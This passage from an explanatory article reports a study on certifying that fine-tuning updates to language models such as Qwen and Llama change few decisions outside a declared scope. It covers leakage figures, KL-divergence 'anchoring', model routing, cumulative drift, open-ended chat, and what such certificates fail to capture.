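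A fourth update went wrong in a similar way. The researchers trained Qwen on 400 false facts to imitate a company correcting a model's factual knowledge. Each target was an answer that Qwen had treated as wrong, and Qwen learned to avoid its preferred answer on every question. Leakage reached 98 percent, and accuracy outside the edited facts fell to 7.6 percent, below the 28.6 percent expected from guessing. Adding 400 true facts to the training data reduced leakage to 12 percent.

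Developers cannot easily solve the problem by declaring a more accurate envelope. A description of what an update was about was barely better than chance at predicting which outside decisions would change. A short trial run of the training predicted them well in most cases, but keeping leakage to 5 percent would have required an envelope containing 19 to 40 percent of all questions, and declaring one that large commits a developer to rather little.

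### Training on the old version's decisions

To explain how much an update leaks, Usama and Qadir used KL divergence to measure how far it moved the model's probabilities on questions outside the envelope. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Across 256 trained variants, ranking the updates by KL divergence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by leakage, with a correlation of 0.94.

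An update can overturn a decision only by closing the gap between the model's first and second choices, and this requires a divergence of at least:

gap² ÷ 2

If the old version gives option A a probability of 60 percent and option B 30 percent, the gap is 0.3, and the divergence has to reach 0.045 before B can become the more likely answer. If the probabilities are 46 and 44 percent, a divergence of 0.0002 can be enough. Small updates therefore mostly change answers where the old version gave the top two options nearly equal probabilities.

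The remedy, which the researchers call anchoring, penalises this movement directly. During training, the developer also gives both versions a set of ordinary prompts and adds a penalty whenever the new version's probabilities depart from the old one's:

total penalty = penalty on the new task + β × average divergence on the ordinary prompts

The developer chooses β, the weight given to staying close to the old version. The prompts don't have to come with correct answers. At β = 1, leakage on Qwen fell from 9.9 to 3.3 percent for the medical update, from 9.5 to 2.2 percent for the legal one and from 21.8 to 1.6 percent for the news rule. None of the original LoRA updates could be certified at a 5 percent limit. With anchoring, all six medical, legal and news updates on the two models passed after 200 to 1,750 decisions, some with a larger β. All six also passed on questions the researchers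 had held out.

Focal distillation, the method that Yan and colleagues used to reduce negative flips, worked less well here. At a low weight, it left 4.2 to 7.5 percent leakage and never passed. At a high weight, it passed, but the gain on the news rule for Qwen shrank from 83 points to 2.4. Focal distillation holds the new version close to the old one on the training questions, which are the ones the developer wants to change, while anchoring does so on the ordinary prompts.

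Anchoring has drawbacks. On a larger set of medical questions, the ordinary update raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the anchored updates raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also removes useful side effects, such as the small gain outside medicine. The ordinary prompts used for anchoring have to match the format people will use with the model, and general chat text barely helped. Retraining all of a model's weights took less than 3 minutes without anchoring and more than 20 minutes with enough anchor prompts to pass. Anchored versions of a third model, Mistral 7B, usually failed at the 5 percent limit.

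Another option is to keep the old version in service and send only requests inside the envelope to the new one. Behaviour outside the envelope then cannot change. Fibresolve does something like this when it uses version 1 for patients with missing measurements. Sorting is easy there because software can detect a missing number, but recognising the subject of a question is harder. In the experiments, the model that sorted the questions identified only 63 to 77 percent of those in scope, and the updates lost 10 to 25 percent of their intended effect.

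Leakage from successive updates can also add up. After four ordinary updates, Qwen's decisions differed from the original model's on 19 percent of questions outside all the declared envelopes, compared with 4.3 percent after four anchored updates. The guaranteed limit for a series is the sum of the limits for each update, so after 20 updates certified at 5 percent each, the limit reaches 100 percent and there is no longer any guarantee.

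### Open-ended answers

The certificates mostly held when the models wrote out their answers to the same multiple-choice questions, but they became harder to obtain as answers became more open-ended. Changing only the batch size altered about 5 percent of short factual answers, and anchored updates altered 10 to 26 percent when the anchor prompts were multiple-choice questions.

No update passed the test on open-ended chat. The researchers gave the models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and had another model judge whether the substance of each reply had changed. Re-batching alone changed 21 percent of replies on Qwen and 11 percent on Llama, so even a model with no update would fail at a 10 percent limit. Ordinary updates changed 40 to 51 percent. Anchored updates changed 23 to 25 percent on Qwen, close to the re-batching noise, and 28 to 36 percent on Llama with the same kind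 of anchor prompts. Anchoring evidently still helps in chat, but the test cannot certify anchored updates there.

Servers that give identical results at every batch size would remove most of this noise. A developer could also try to certify only the change beyond the noise, a problem that Usama and Qadir leave open. For now the method suits systems that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as Fibresolve or a program that sorts customers' emails, but not the chatbots whose updates caused most of the complaints in 2025 and 2026.

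### Harm that a certificate can miss

A certificate limits only the average amount of change outside the envelope, so a group can be badly affected even when the average is low. One anchored version of the false-facts update leaked only 5.3 percent overall on Qwen but changed about nine in ten answers about people and things closely related to the edited ones. A developer concerned about a particular language or group of patients needs a separate certificate for it.

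With a five percent limit, a service that handles a million requests a day outside the envelope could change up to 50,000 decisions a day and keep its certificate. The certificate applies only to traffic like the sample, so it may no longer hold if new kinds of user arrive. It also means little unless the reader knows how large the envelope is, since a developer who declared every possible input would have no leakage at all.

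The certificate also does not show whether a change is good or bad. A corrected error outside the envelope counts as leakage, just as a new error does, and the new version can get everything inside the envelope wrong without affecting the result.

Three of the updates that passed on the held-back questions were medical updates whose intended gain was too small to confirm. Their measured effect on medical questions ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.9. The developer still needs questions with known answers to find out whether an update improved the answers it was meant to change.
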